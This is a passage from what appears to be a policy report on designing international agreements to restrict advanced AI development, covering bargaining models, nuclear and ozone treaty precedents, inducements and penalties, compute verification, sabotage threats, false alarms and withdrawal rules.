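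In the model, two states hold different amounts of AI knowledge, measured in discoveries. A state can do research for a period, which lowers its payoff by 1. The research may produce a discovery, and it may cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery brings benefits in every later period. The two states split the benefits of what both know, and the leader keeps the benefits of what it alone knows. At a point neither state can predict, the next discovery turns out to be transformative AI. The state that makes it gains in every period from then on, and the other loses.

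Under the bargain, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts researching, both race from then on. The leader is guaranteed to win, the follower gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, and both avoid the accidents the follower would have caused.

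#### The worked example

In one example, a period of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each new discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. A discovery yields 0.9 per period. One state's research lowers each state's payoff by 0.25 per period through expected accidents. The winner gains 1 in every later period, the loser loses 4, and the discount factor is 0.95.

Stafford and Trager find that both states keep the bargain when the gap is two discoveries. At a gap of one the follower defects, and at three or more the leader does. Solving their model with these numbers shows how large each state's incentive is:

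| Gap, in discoveries | Follower's chance of winning a race | Follower's gain from keeping the bargain instead of racing | Leader's gain from sharing instead of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 |

The bargain holds only when the follower is two discoveries behind. At a gap of one, the follower's chance of winning is too good to give up, and at a gap of three, the leader is safe enough to stop sharing. Even at a gap of two, the bargain holds narrowly, because the leader's gain of 0.8 is less than the cost of one period of research.

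The leader shares because it is afraid of losing. If the loser's loss is only 1 per period instead of 4, the leader prefers to race however large or small its lead, and no bargain is possible. Higher stakes can therefore make this kind of cooperation easier.

#### Why money may not work as well

If the leader paid the follower in money, the gap would widen with each new discovery. A follower that starts two discoveries behind would see its chance of winning a race fall from 24% to 12% after the leader's next two discoveries. The leader would have less reason to pay and might eventually stop. A follower that expects this will resume racing before its chances get too low, and a leader that expects the follower to resume will never start paying. If the leader shares technology instead, the gap stays constant, so the follower's threat to resume racing stays just as strong.

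Money can work when discoveries come slowly, because the payments may then last long enough to satisfy the follower. Stafford and Trager find some cases in which only money works. Technology sharing works better when ordinary advances come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off.

#### Conditions and limits

For the bargain to work only at a moderate gap between leader and follower, as in the example, discoveries must be likely enough, each must have a low enough chance of being transformative, and the stakes of the race must be high. The benefits of ordinary AI must also fall in a middle range. If they are small, a follower far enough behind gives up without being offered anything, and if they are too large, the bargain fails at every gap.

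States can have reason to comply even when monitoring is imperfect. In one extension of the model, the follower can research in secret but can't openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose the research. In some cases the follower still does better by complying, because it saves the cost of research and receives the leader's technology anyway. In another extension, the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands one over on a fixed schedule. That bargain can collapse through bad luck, because the follower can't distinguish a leader that has found nothing new for a while from one that is holding back.

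The model covers only two states and leaves out sabotage and war. It also assumes that both sides can count units of knowledge. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could instead hand over all its research up to a certain date.

The larger difficulty for anyone drafting a pause is that the leader in this model goes on to build transformative AI alone, and the follower accepts defeat. In the numerical example, the follower ends up slightly worse off than if all AI research had stopped, while the leader ends up far better off. Such a leader would refuse a pause unless it feared the technology itself, and the follower's government would have to justify accepting defeat to its own military. The model's explanation of why a giver keeps giving is more useful to a drafter than the bargain itself.

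### The nuclear bargain

The nearest precedent is the NPT. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop nuclear weapons from spreading. States without the weapons objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. In 1958, American intelligence had listed some of these objectors among the countries that could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the final text promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful nuclear uses.

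Stafford and Trager see this as an example of their model. In their account, the nuclear powers made the offer because several states were close enough to building a bomb to worry them, and most of the others accepted because they weren't close. But they also cite Dane Swango, who argues that the United States had no commitment to such a trade when it ratified the treaty and points out that it shared nuclear technology with some states outside the treaty. Suppliers began to make aid conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements only after India's nuclear test in 1974. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of aid then persuaded some states to join.

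Civilian nuclear aid may also have helped some states towards a bomb. Several statistical studies found that states receiving it were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although one also found that NPT members were less likely to start a weapons programme. The problem is worse for AI, because the methods and chips that run a hospital's diagnostic system can also help train a forbidden model.

About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. The non-proliferation bargain and American security guarantees probably both deserve some credit, but nobody has cleanly separated their effects. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, concedes in The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction* that the regime has failed to stop several countries, but he considers it one of the world's last points of stability.

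### How many states will join without an inducement

In the Stafford-Trager model, each state knows that the bargain fails without it. But when many states share the benefits of restraint, each may prefer to stay out and let the others exercise restraint. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) works out how many will still join.

Suppose each state that holds back loses 2.5 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. One state acting alone would get 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, and two acting together would each get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so neither group would hold back. Three would each get 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one of the three left, the other two would stop holding back and everyone would get 0, so all three stay. A fourth state stays out because it already gets 3 without holding back, and joining would leave it with only 4 − 2.5 = 1.5.

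The coalition therefore has three members whether the world has three states or two hundred. With ten states, it produces a total gain of 22.5, which is 30% of the 75 that all ten would produce if they held back. With a hundred states, it produces about 3% of the possible gain.

In this model, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the ratio of cost to benefit. Large coalitions form when there is little to gain from them. For example, if restraint cost 9.5, all ten states would join, but each would gain only 0.5.

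Threatening to punish an outsider doesn't solve this unless the members would carry out the threat. Suppose four states are cooperating and one cheats, then offers to make amends by being the only one to hold back for a while. The other three would get 1 each by accepting this penance but 1.5 each by returning to full cooperation at once, so they forgive the cheater, as it expected they would. With three states, each of the two victims would get 1 from the penance and only 0.5 from forgiving, so the punishment is credible.

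The figure of three members depends on the costs and benefits. A different model in the FAO report, with rising costs, also gives three members out of ten countries, with each member earning 4,600 and each outsider 6,200. Other cost functions in the same report give results ranging from no members to every country joining.

Actual treaties are larger than these models predict. The average environmental agreement has 25 members, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. Many may be large because they require little of their members, as Downs and colleagues would expect. Another reason, according to Harstad, is that if an important country stays out, the others can sign a short agreement and wait for it to return to negotiations. The prospect of this worse agreement encourages the country to join in the first place. Harstad therefore advises letting the states that have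 joined decide how long the agreement lasts. Members of an AI treaty could set a two-year term if a major chip-making state stays out and a longer one if it joins, though short terms are harder to enforce.

#### How AI differs

An AI agreement needs fewer states than a climate treaty because only a handful can train the most advanced models or make the chips for them. Barrett's result is much less discouraging for three states than for two hundred.

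But an outsider to an AI agreement could do far more damage than one in Barrett's example, where an outsider denies each of the others a benefit of 1. If one uncontrolled superintelligent system would be a catastrophe for everyone, as the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues, one outsider could destroy the agreement's whole benefit.

That makes free-riding less attractive. Suppose ten states can build such a system, each loses 2.5 by holding back, and each gains 10 only if all of them hold back. A state that leaves avoids the loss of 2.5 but gives up the gain of 10, so all ten stay. However, a state that expects to control the system and win will leave if it values that chance at more than the 7.5 it gets from staying.

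The other nine states could pay the one that is confident of winning to stay, since they stand to lose 7.5 each if it leaves. But any of the ten could then claim the same confidence and ask for the same payment. Drafters should be wary of offering generous terms to the last state to sign, because such terms give every state a reason to delay signing.

### What the Montreal Protocol did about outsiders

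The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals reduced the benefit of staying out. It banned members from trading with non-members in CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, and in products containing or made with them, so a company couldn't escape the rules by moving its factory to a non-member country and exporting back to members. In 1990, the parties also agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying.

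The effect of a trade ban grows with membership. In Barrett's example, without a ban, a state does 1.5 better by staying out than by joining, however many others have joined. Suppose each member closes a market worth 0.2 to the outsider and loses nothing by doing so. With seven members the outsider loses 1.4 and stays out, but with eight it loses 1.6 and joins. Every remaining state then joins too, but someone has to bring the first eight together. It would help if the treaty took effect only once eight states had ratified it.

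Some evidence suggests that these measures mattered. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring free-riding and helping to enforce compliance, and notes that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had nothing similar. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, soon after the parties created the fund. The timing suggests that the money may have persuaded them, though the trade ban was also becoming more costly to outsiders.

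The evidence on the other side comes from Barrett's own earlier work. The FAO report cites a 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that taking part in the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, some 65 times the cost. It had already banned CFCs in aerosols in the late 1970s. The report concludes that the protocol may not have achieved much more than governments would have done anyway.

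The two accounts fit together fairly well. Rich countries needed little persuading under the Montreal Protocol, so the trade ban and the fund mattered mainly for poorer countries and for stopping production from moving to them. This was a modest success for inducements, and it began from a better position than an AI agreement would. A state that pauses AI gains little if its rivals carry on, so an AI agreement would need inducements for the main powers.

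### Inducements proposed for AI

The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes denying chips to outsiders and letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes. Richer members would help poorer ones meet the costs. Members would also ban imports of outsiders' AI services and impose wider sanctions if necessary. Other proposals would give members a share of the profits from AI and a place in joint research projects.

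| Inducement | Who pays | Whether the promise stays credible | Effect of self-sufficiency in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of advanced chips | The leader, by giving up some of its lead | Suppliers can stop future deliveries but can't recover past ones | Weakens quickly |
| Supervised compute | The states that host the clusters | The host can cut off a violator the same day, but might also do so in an unrelated dispute | Weakens as the state builds its own clusters |
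| A share of economic gains | The leader's taxpayers or AI companies | Doubtful if the leader is pulling ahead | Weakens more slowly, as the state earns more from its own AI |
| A role in joint projects | All members, in money and staff | Fairly credible while the project needs each member | May grow stronger, since the state has more to contribute |
| General trade sanctions | Exporters and consumers on both sides | Doubtful against a large economy | Little direct effect |
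| Import bans on AI services | Members' consumers, through higher prices | Good, because members' own AI companies will lobby to keep the ban | Little, since it depends on access to markets |

#### Chips and supervised compute

Chips wear out and become obsolete, so even a state that owns its chips continues to benefit from access to new ones. A large delivery would still let it go without new chips for some time. A supplier should therefore send small, regular shipments, each after a satisfactory inspection report.

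Supervised compute is safer for the leader because the chips stay in its territory or under joint watch. It is worse for the follower, because a state that runs its hospitals and banks on a rival's clusters gains no ability to race if the rival cuts it off. If the leader keeps advancing, the follower's threat to race weakens every year, as it would if the follower were paid in money. In a real pause the leader stops advancing, so its promise to keep providing compute should stay credible for longer. Putting some of the clusters in a third country would also help.

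China's shortage of chips will probably last until at least 2028, and either offer would be most valuable before then. A drafter could use that time to build up benefits that don't depend on the shortage.

#### Shared gains and joint projects

A leader's promise to share the wealth from superintelligence is weak if the sharing happens only after the leader has won. In the Stafford-Trager model, the leader never shares the final discovery, because the follower can no longer do anything about it. A follower should ask for its share before the leader wins, or for assets it can hold, such as part-ownership of AI companies or data centres on its own soil. But a follower that receives everything at once has less reason to keep complying, so its share should arrive in yearly instalments.

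Joint projects are most useful where the knowledge is safe to share. Work on preventing accidents benefits both sides even if one of them later leaves. A joint project to build more capable systems would give each member's engineers the experience they need for a breakout, and they would keep that experience if their state left.

#### Sanctions and import bans

Sanctions are the least reliable of these benefits and penalties for the states that matter most. The United States and China buy a great deal from each other, so each would hurt itself by imposing broad sanctions, and the other would expect it to relent. Severe sanctions on North Korea, a far weaker country, did not make it give up its nuclear weapons.

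An import ban on AI services is narrower and easier to sustain. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that companies outside the agreement could undercut members' companies, which have to pay for safety and monitoring, and would then lobby their own governments against joining. A ban would lead them to support the agreement instead. It would do little to stop a government that wants AI for its army rather than for export.

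#### What the follower can offer

Almost everything in the table goes from the leader to the follower, but the leader may be the one reluctant to join. China can't offer the United States better chips, but it could offer long-term supplies of rare earths or better access to its market, delivered year by year. It could also accept a limit on its own chip production, which would slow the shift in power that gives the leader a reason to act early. That limit may be worth the most to Washington, and Beijing would find it the hardest concession to make for the same reason.

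### How harsh the penalties should be

Harsher penalties make cheating less attractive, but they also make joining riskier, because inspectors can wrongly find a complying state guilty. Suppose that, before any penalty, a state gets 3 from complying, 5 from cheating and 1 from staying out. The penalty has to be large enough that cheating yields less on average than complying, but small enough that complying still yields more than 1 on average.

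| Chance that inspectors catch a cheat | Chance that they wrongly accuse a complying state | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Largest penalty at which the state joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 4.4 | 40 |
| 30% | 10% | 10 | 20 |
| 20% | 10% | 20 | 20 |
| 20% | 15% | 40 | 13 |

In the last row, no penalty works because any penalty large enough to deter cheating would keep an honest state from joining. Better inspections, unlike changes to the penalty, widen the range of workable penalties by lowering the minimum needed to deter cheating and raising the maximum an honest state would accept.

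A state that becomes self-sufficient has more to gain outside the agreement. If staying out is worth 2 instead of 1, the largest penalty the state will accept falls by half. In the second row it drops to 10, which is also the smallest penalty that deters cheating, so there is no range of penalties left to choose from.

A state can also leave to avoid a penalty. At a discount factor of 0.9, losing 2 in every period is equivalent to losing about 20 today, so this state would leave rather than accept a penalty much larger than that. Barrett points out that a violator cannot harm the other members more by cheating than by leaving. A punishment severe enough to deter leaving is therefore also severe enough to deter cheating, provided the other members find out.

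A continuing benefit eases the trade-off. If members receive an extra 1 per period, the largest acceptable penalty in the third row rises from 20 to 30, while the smallest that deters cheating stays at 20. Applying the chip restrictions and import bans to every outsider has a similar effect, because a state can no longer escape them by leaving. But the coalition has to be strong enough to impose them. If the outsider is the United States or China, it can retaliate with its own restrictions, and smaller members may choose to trade with it instead of the coalition.

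## Detecting violations, responding to them and handling withdrawal

The size of a workable penalty depends on how often inspectors catch a violator and how often they wrongly accuse an honest state. Nuclear inspectors can estimate both rates from decades of practice. No government has yet inspected another's AI projects under a treaty, so drafters of an AI agreement have to estimate the rates from proposals and from the record of weapons inspections.

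### What inspectors need to observe

When a company breaks a rule, its government can question the firm's chip suppliers, cloud providers and banks, but all of them may be helping if the government itself runs the violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, addresses this harder case for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

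Verification can be divided into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that a state used its declared chips as it reported, that the resulting models meet the rules, that the known data centres did no unreported work, and that the state has no hidden data centres. Some rules need fewer checks. To verify a cap on how many chips a state owns, inspectors need a declaration and a search for hidden chips, but don't need to know what any chip is doing. This is another reason to apply hardware limits before a cap on training runs.

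The search for hidden chips is the weakest part of detecting violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that they focus mostly on chips already under supervision. It cites Epoch AI's attempt to trace the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips from public sources. Epoch AI matched 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the data centres it identified house only about 15% of the total. Of the 4.5 million chips without a matched owner, it attributes 1.1 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

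Intelligence agencies could presumably do better than Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. But as algorithms improve, a dangerous project will need fewer chips, and smaller sites will start to matter. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail.

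*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes relying mainly on tracking chips instead of looking for secret buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre. The millions of chips already sold are harder to track because nobody kept a central record of where they went.

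### How ready the methods are

Scher and Thiergart, writing for MIRI, estimated how soon each method could work if governments made it a priority. They rated the feasibility of every method in this table as high, except for devices fitted beside existing chips, which they gave no single rating.

| Method | What it can show | Time needed, as estimated in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, owners and locations | Whether a state's declared chips add up | Under a year |
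| Inspectors counting chips | Whether declared chips are where the register puts them | Under a year |
| Joint monitoring of data-centre entrances and exits | Whether chips come or go | Under two years |
| Devices fitted beside existing chips | Where the chips are and what they are doing | One to two years to develop, then about a year to make and fit |
| Location checks built into chips | Roughly where each chip is | Two to four years |
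| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in a state's account | Under a year |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | Under a year |
| Satellite images | Construction of large data centres, chip factories and power plants | Under a year |

These are two researchers' estimates, not the results of trials. Baker and colleagues agree that states could start interviews and whistleblower programmes with little preparation, but they think a determined state could probably defeat the technical methods until engineers have made much more progress.

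Work published in 2026 hasn't changed this much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though inspectors are expensive and can't watch a site continuously. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a device that would record the data passing through a data centre so that both sides could check it later. The device is still a schematic design, and the paper doesn't cover undeclared chips.

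Little money has gone into the technology for detecting violations. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for security processors of the kind Aarne and Petrie propose, and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related chip mechanisms after an announcement in 2025. Deployment would cost far more, since precise monitoring might require millions of sensors, one for every AI chip. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate. Storing the records that inspectors need would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running a large model.

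Random sampling can also keep costs down. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors run extensive tests on a random sample of the finished security devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a factory had produced 1,000 compromised devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. Testing one in 200 would raise that chance to 99%.

Whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know about a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance that at least one would report it is 94%. With 30 people, it is 26%. Baker and colleagues warn that future projects may need fewer people because AI companies are automating their research. The assumption of independence is also optimistic in a country where the security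 services watch everyone on the project. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands, but its first senior defector took fourteen years to appear.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's cooperation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from governments rather than from its own inspectors. A smaller state could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has its own reasons to do so.

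### How inspection can expose a state to attack

Inspectors who can prove that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states seldom limit their arms. Monitoring has to reveal enough to detect cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking than by keeping the deal, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

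In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret, and the other, which monitors it, might respond with war or an arms race. Suppose the issues in dispute are worth 10 to the two states together, and each discounts the next period by 10%. Without a deal, the monitoring state attacks, which leaves it with 6 and the other state with 2. A secret weapons programme lowers the arming state's payoff by 0.1 per period and has a 20% chance of succeeding in each period. Success would raise that state's prospects from 2 to 7. By their condition, a deal can hold without inspectors if foreign intelligence has at least a 31% chance of noticing the programme in any given period.

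If intelligence has only a 20% chance of detecting cheating in each period, the states need inspectors. Suppose the inspectors also learn where the other state is weak, so that an attack would give the attacker 7.5 and its victim 1.5. The inspecting state won't keep a deal worth less than 7.5 to it, which leaves at most 2.5 for the state under inspection. That state then has so little to lose that it will cheat unless inspectors have about a 99% chance of catching it in each period, triple the chance the deal would require without this modest leak of military information.

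Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept limits on Germany without them. The most successful agreement of that time covered large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most American-Soviet agreements limited weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

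A state with something to hide would also claim to fear spying, so a state's stated reasons prove little. Iraq is the most persuasive case because searches after the 2003 invasion found no active weapons programmes that its obstruction could have been hiding. The theory still allows for inspections, since states agreed to them when they judged the risk to be mild. According to New Books Network, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) adds that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

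An inspector in an AI data centre might see a model, its code or the military work it does. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's view is that an ideal scheme would prove that a state is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could do this. Some simpler measures might help sooner. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of about 128 and restricting the flow of data between groups, which would prevent large training runs but still let the chips answer users' text questions. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without reading any code. States could also keep AI data centres away from military bases, so that inspectors don't have to enter a base to visit a data centre.

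### Verification alone or chips that enforce the rules

Aarne and Petrie compare agreements that use chips to report violations with agreements that use chips to prevent them. If the chips only report, a state can break the rules at any time, but the others can see the violation and resume racing at once. If the chips enforce the rules, they block forbidden work, and the rules can change only when all the parties, or a large majority, have signed the change. To leave, a state would have to build up a stock of unrestricted chips, which would give the others time to react.

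Enforcing limits through the chips themselves looks safer than reporting alone only as long as no state can defeat the enforcement. A state that found a flaw affecting many chips at once could start racing while its rivals' chips were still locked. If changing the rules required every party's signature, that state could also block the change needed to unlock its rivals' chips. Under reporting alone, those chips would not be locked in the first place.

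In Aarne and Petrie's inequality, this difference can determine whether a state defects. In their main example, a state that defects first expects a payoff of 1.35 times its chance of winning, compared with 1 for staying in the agreement. If its rival can respond quickly and the state has a 60% chance of winning, it expects 0.81 and complies. If the state has defeated the enforcement system and has a 90% chance, it expects about 1.22 and defects. Aarne and Petrie conclude that reporting alone would probably be more stable.

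Aarne and Petrie see two points in favor of enforcement over reporting. An agreement based on reporting leaves both states with large stocks of unrestricted chips, a problem Forethought calls "dry tinder", though the danger could discourage defection. Enforcement would also be better if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, since no response would be fast enough, but they don't find that plausible at present.

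Combining the designs by giving each government an emergency key to its own chips would make the agreement depend on verification again, because a government that can unlock its chips at will is no longer bound by them. A narrower form of enforcement may be more useful, in which chips need an operating licence that the parties renew regularly. If a state reported chips missing, the parties could stop renewing those chips' licences, so an honest loss would cause much less suspicion.

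*Treaty-Following AI* proposes enforcing treaties through AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. States would build their agents to refuse any instruction that breached a named treaty. This could reduce everyday violations by ministries and armed forces, but the other parties would still have to check that a state was using those agents and had not kept unrestricted ones.

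### Which responses a state would carry out

A state that suspects a violation can respond in several ways. Baker and colleagues propose the first four responses in this table, which become more intrusive from top to bottom.

| Response | Cost to the state that responds | Likelihood that it would follow through |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | Very little, unless the question reveals a secret source | High |
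| Investigate the suspected site more closely | Inspectors' time | High, if the treaty already grants access |
| Demand deeper access, such as to code | It may have to grant the same access later | Fairly high |
| Demand that suspected data centres shut down during the inquiry | Little, but the accused state loses a great deal | High, though the accused state may refuse |
| Suspend the limit that the other side broke | More danger from AI | High, unless it fears a race more than defeat |
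| Impose economic sanctions | Lost trade | Low between the United States and China |
| Sabotage the other side's project | Retaliation and possibly war | Uncertain |

Refusing to cooperate should itself count as a violation. Otherwise, a guilty state could turn away inspectors and then point out that nobody had proved its guilt.

#### Matching suspension

If one state exceeds a limit, the other can suspend the same limit until the violator complies again. The violator loses its advantage, and the rest of the agreement survives. In the opening table of payoffs, the victim gets 1 by racing and 0 by complying alone, so it has a reason to carry out a threat to suspend the limit. Gan's frightened leader has no such reason, because that leader prefers waiting to racing. For such a state, withholding chips or supervised compute from the violator is a better response, because it harms the violator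 without making AI more dangerous.

Governments may also stay quiet to save the agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, claims that the United States is "loath to call out" violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The United States protested for five years before it left the INF Treaty, which partly supports this claim, though waiting also gave it time to gather evidence and persuade its allies.

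A treaty can make inaction harder by starting the suspension automatically unless the accused state admits inspectors within, say, 30 days. The government that discovers a violation then only has to let the process continue.

#### Sanctions

The 2015 Iran deal applied the same idea to sanctions. If a party complained that Iran was in serious breach, earlier United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025. Russia and China couldn't veto the return of sanctions, but they refused to recognise it and couldn't be made to enforce them. If the violator were the United States or China, many more countries would have reasons to ignore the violation.

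#### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states can deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival approaching a decisive advantage could begin with covert cyberattacks on the rival's training runs. If those failed, it could attack the power supply or cooling of the data centres and, in the extreme case, bomb them. The paper argues that the leading powers are already in this position, because none would accept permanent subordination and AI projects are easy to disrupt. It recommends that governments make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centres far from cities.

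A threat of sabotage works only if the state making it would carry it out. Suppose that a state rates the harm of losing the race at 10 and the harm of war at 50, and that sabotage would halve its rival's chance of success. If sabotage carried a 2% risk of war, it would be worthwhile only when the rival had more than a 20% chance of success. At a 10% risk, it would never be worthwhile. Covert cyberattacks are therefore a more credible threat than missiles against a country with nuclear weapons, because they are less likely to start a war. A government that considered defeat as bad as war would accept much larger risks, and Hendrycks et al. rely on this assumption.

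Another objection is that sabotage may only cause delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. An AI project could also recover, since damage to chips doesn't erase what its researchers know. Defenders of the strategy can reply that a few months' delay may be enough to restart a rival programme or open talks, and that the attacker can strike again. That seems right if AI is improving slowly, but if it were improving very fast, even one failed attack might leave no time for another.

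It is also unclear when a state should strike. An agreement would help, because a treaty violation is a clearer signal than a rival's general progress, but a mistaken attack would do far more harm than a mistaken suspension. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect espionage to supply the evidence, but it might reveal a large project without showing what the project is for or how close it is to a decisive capability.

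The threat of sabotage also makes states less willing to accept inspection, because an attacker could use a register of data centres to find targets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, each declaration raises the value of an attack. India and Pakistan faced a similar problem with their nuclear installations. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, despite several armed clashes. An AI agreement could likewise protect only declared data centres that admit inspectors. This would give states a reason to declare their sites, though the protection would last only as long as both sides respected it.

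### False alarms and small breaches

A test that is nearly always right can still produce many false accusations. Suppose an agreement covers 200 data centres and inspectors test each one monthly, which makes 2,400 tests a year. Only one of those tests is at a site that is breaking the rules, and the test has a 90% chance of detecting a real violation.

| Chance that a test wrongly flags an honest site | Wrongful alarms per year | Share of all alarms that are real |
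|---|---|---|
| 5% | 120 | Under 1% |
| 1% | 24 | About 4% |
| 0.1% | 2.4 | About 27% |

At an error rate of 1%, the parties would face a false alarm every two weeks. If they suspended the limits for two months after each alarm, the limits would almost never apply. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out this problem by assuming that monitoring produces no false alarms.

If inspectors checked every alarm again, using a different method with the same error rates, wrongful alarms would fall from 24 a year to 0.24, or roughly one every four years. About 77% of confirmed alarms would be real, and the chance of catching the violation would fall only from 90% to 81%. This works only if the two methods make different mistakes. Measuring the same site's power use twice would probably repeat the error.

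The first alarm should therefore lead to questions and a second check, with a penalty only if the check confirms a violation. The United States and the Soviet Union created a standing commission in 1972 to discuss doubts about compliance in private. An AI agreement needs a similar body, with deadlines short enough to leave time for a response. If a violation might be close to succeeding, the parties could shut down the suspected site during the second check. To discourage frivolous demands for shutdowns, the agreement could require the accuser to shut down an equal amount of its own compute for the same period.

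Small breaches need a response too, because a state could gain a lot from many of them. If a state runs a forbidden project for three months with a one-in-four chance of discovery, a penalty equal to three months' gain recovers only a quarter of that gain on average. Removing the expected profit takes a penalty equal to at least twelve months' gain, which few governments would impose for a single minor breach. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for ambiguous violations, and a treaty could add these up, so that a third unexplained breach in two years brought the full penalty. Honest mistakes would also add up, so a state should be able to clear its record by correcting an error before anyone else finds it.

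### Notice and duties that survive withdrawal

Under Article X of the NPT, a state can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It has to tell the other parties and the Security Council what those events are, but it doesn't need their agreement. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. When it left in January 2003, it claimed that it had only one day of notice left. An AI treaty should require a state that halts its withdrawal to serve the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

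A notice period is most useful if the limits and inspections stay in force until it ends. The departing and remaining states can then restart their research on the same day. Gan's leader may need a month or two to restart, so three months could be enough for that, but it leaves little time to negotiate. A year would allow for talks, but a government in a hurry might prefer a secret violation to waiting that long, particularly if detection is slow. The parties should therefore inspect a departing state more often from the day it gives notice.

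Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawal ends a state's future obligations but not the legal consequences of what it did as a member, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The Security Council applied the same principle to the NPT in 2009, affirming that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. Regular NPT inspections nevertheless end with membership. Some suppliers of nuclear equipment have addressed this by reserving the right to demand the equipment back if the buyer withdraws.

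An AI agreement could require a departing state to return the chips it received as a member or keep them under inspection, and to protect any secrets it learned from inspecting other states. A state that has decided to race may ignore both duties. Renewable operating licences would make the duty on chips easier to enforce, because suppliers could stop renewing the licences.

### Temporary escape clauses

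A government sometimes wants to break one rule for a short time without leaving the agreement. Trade agreements let governments do this by restoring some tariffs when imports surge. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) shows why such escape clauses can make an agreement last longer. In its model, domestic pressure on each government rises and falls unpredictably. A government under unusual pressure can break the rules for a period if it accepts a penalty, and cooperation then continues.

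The penalty for using an escape clause has to be high enough to discourage routine use and low enough that a government in trouble would rather accept it than defect. In the opening example, cheating brings an immediate gain of 2. With a discount factor of 0.9 and detection after one period, the government loses 18 if the agreement ends. Suppose an emergency occasionally raises the gain from cheating to 22. Without an escape clause, the government then breaks the agreement. If emergencies have a 10% chance of occurring each year, the agreement has only a 35% chance of surviving ten years. If we ignore later emergencies, any penalty between 2 and 18 leads the government to use the escape clause in an emergency and comply the rest of the time.

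Escape clauses are easier to use in trade than in AI because a government can remove a temporary tariff, but it can't make its researchers forget what they learned from a forbidden training run. An escape clause for AI should therefore cover only acts that the state can reverse, such as running existing models on more chips than the limit allows during a cyberattack or an epidemic. In return, the state could be required to stay below the limit for a longer period afterwards, with inspectors on site throughout. An exemption from the cap on training would let a state carry out part of a breakout in exchange for accepting such restrictions later.

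### Fixed terms and renewal

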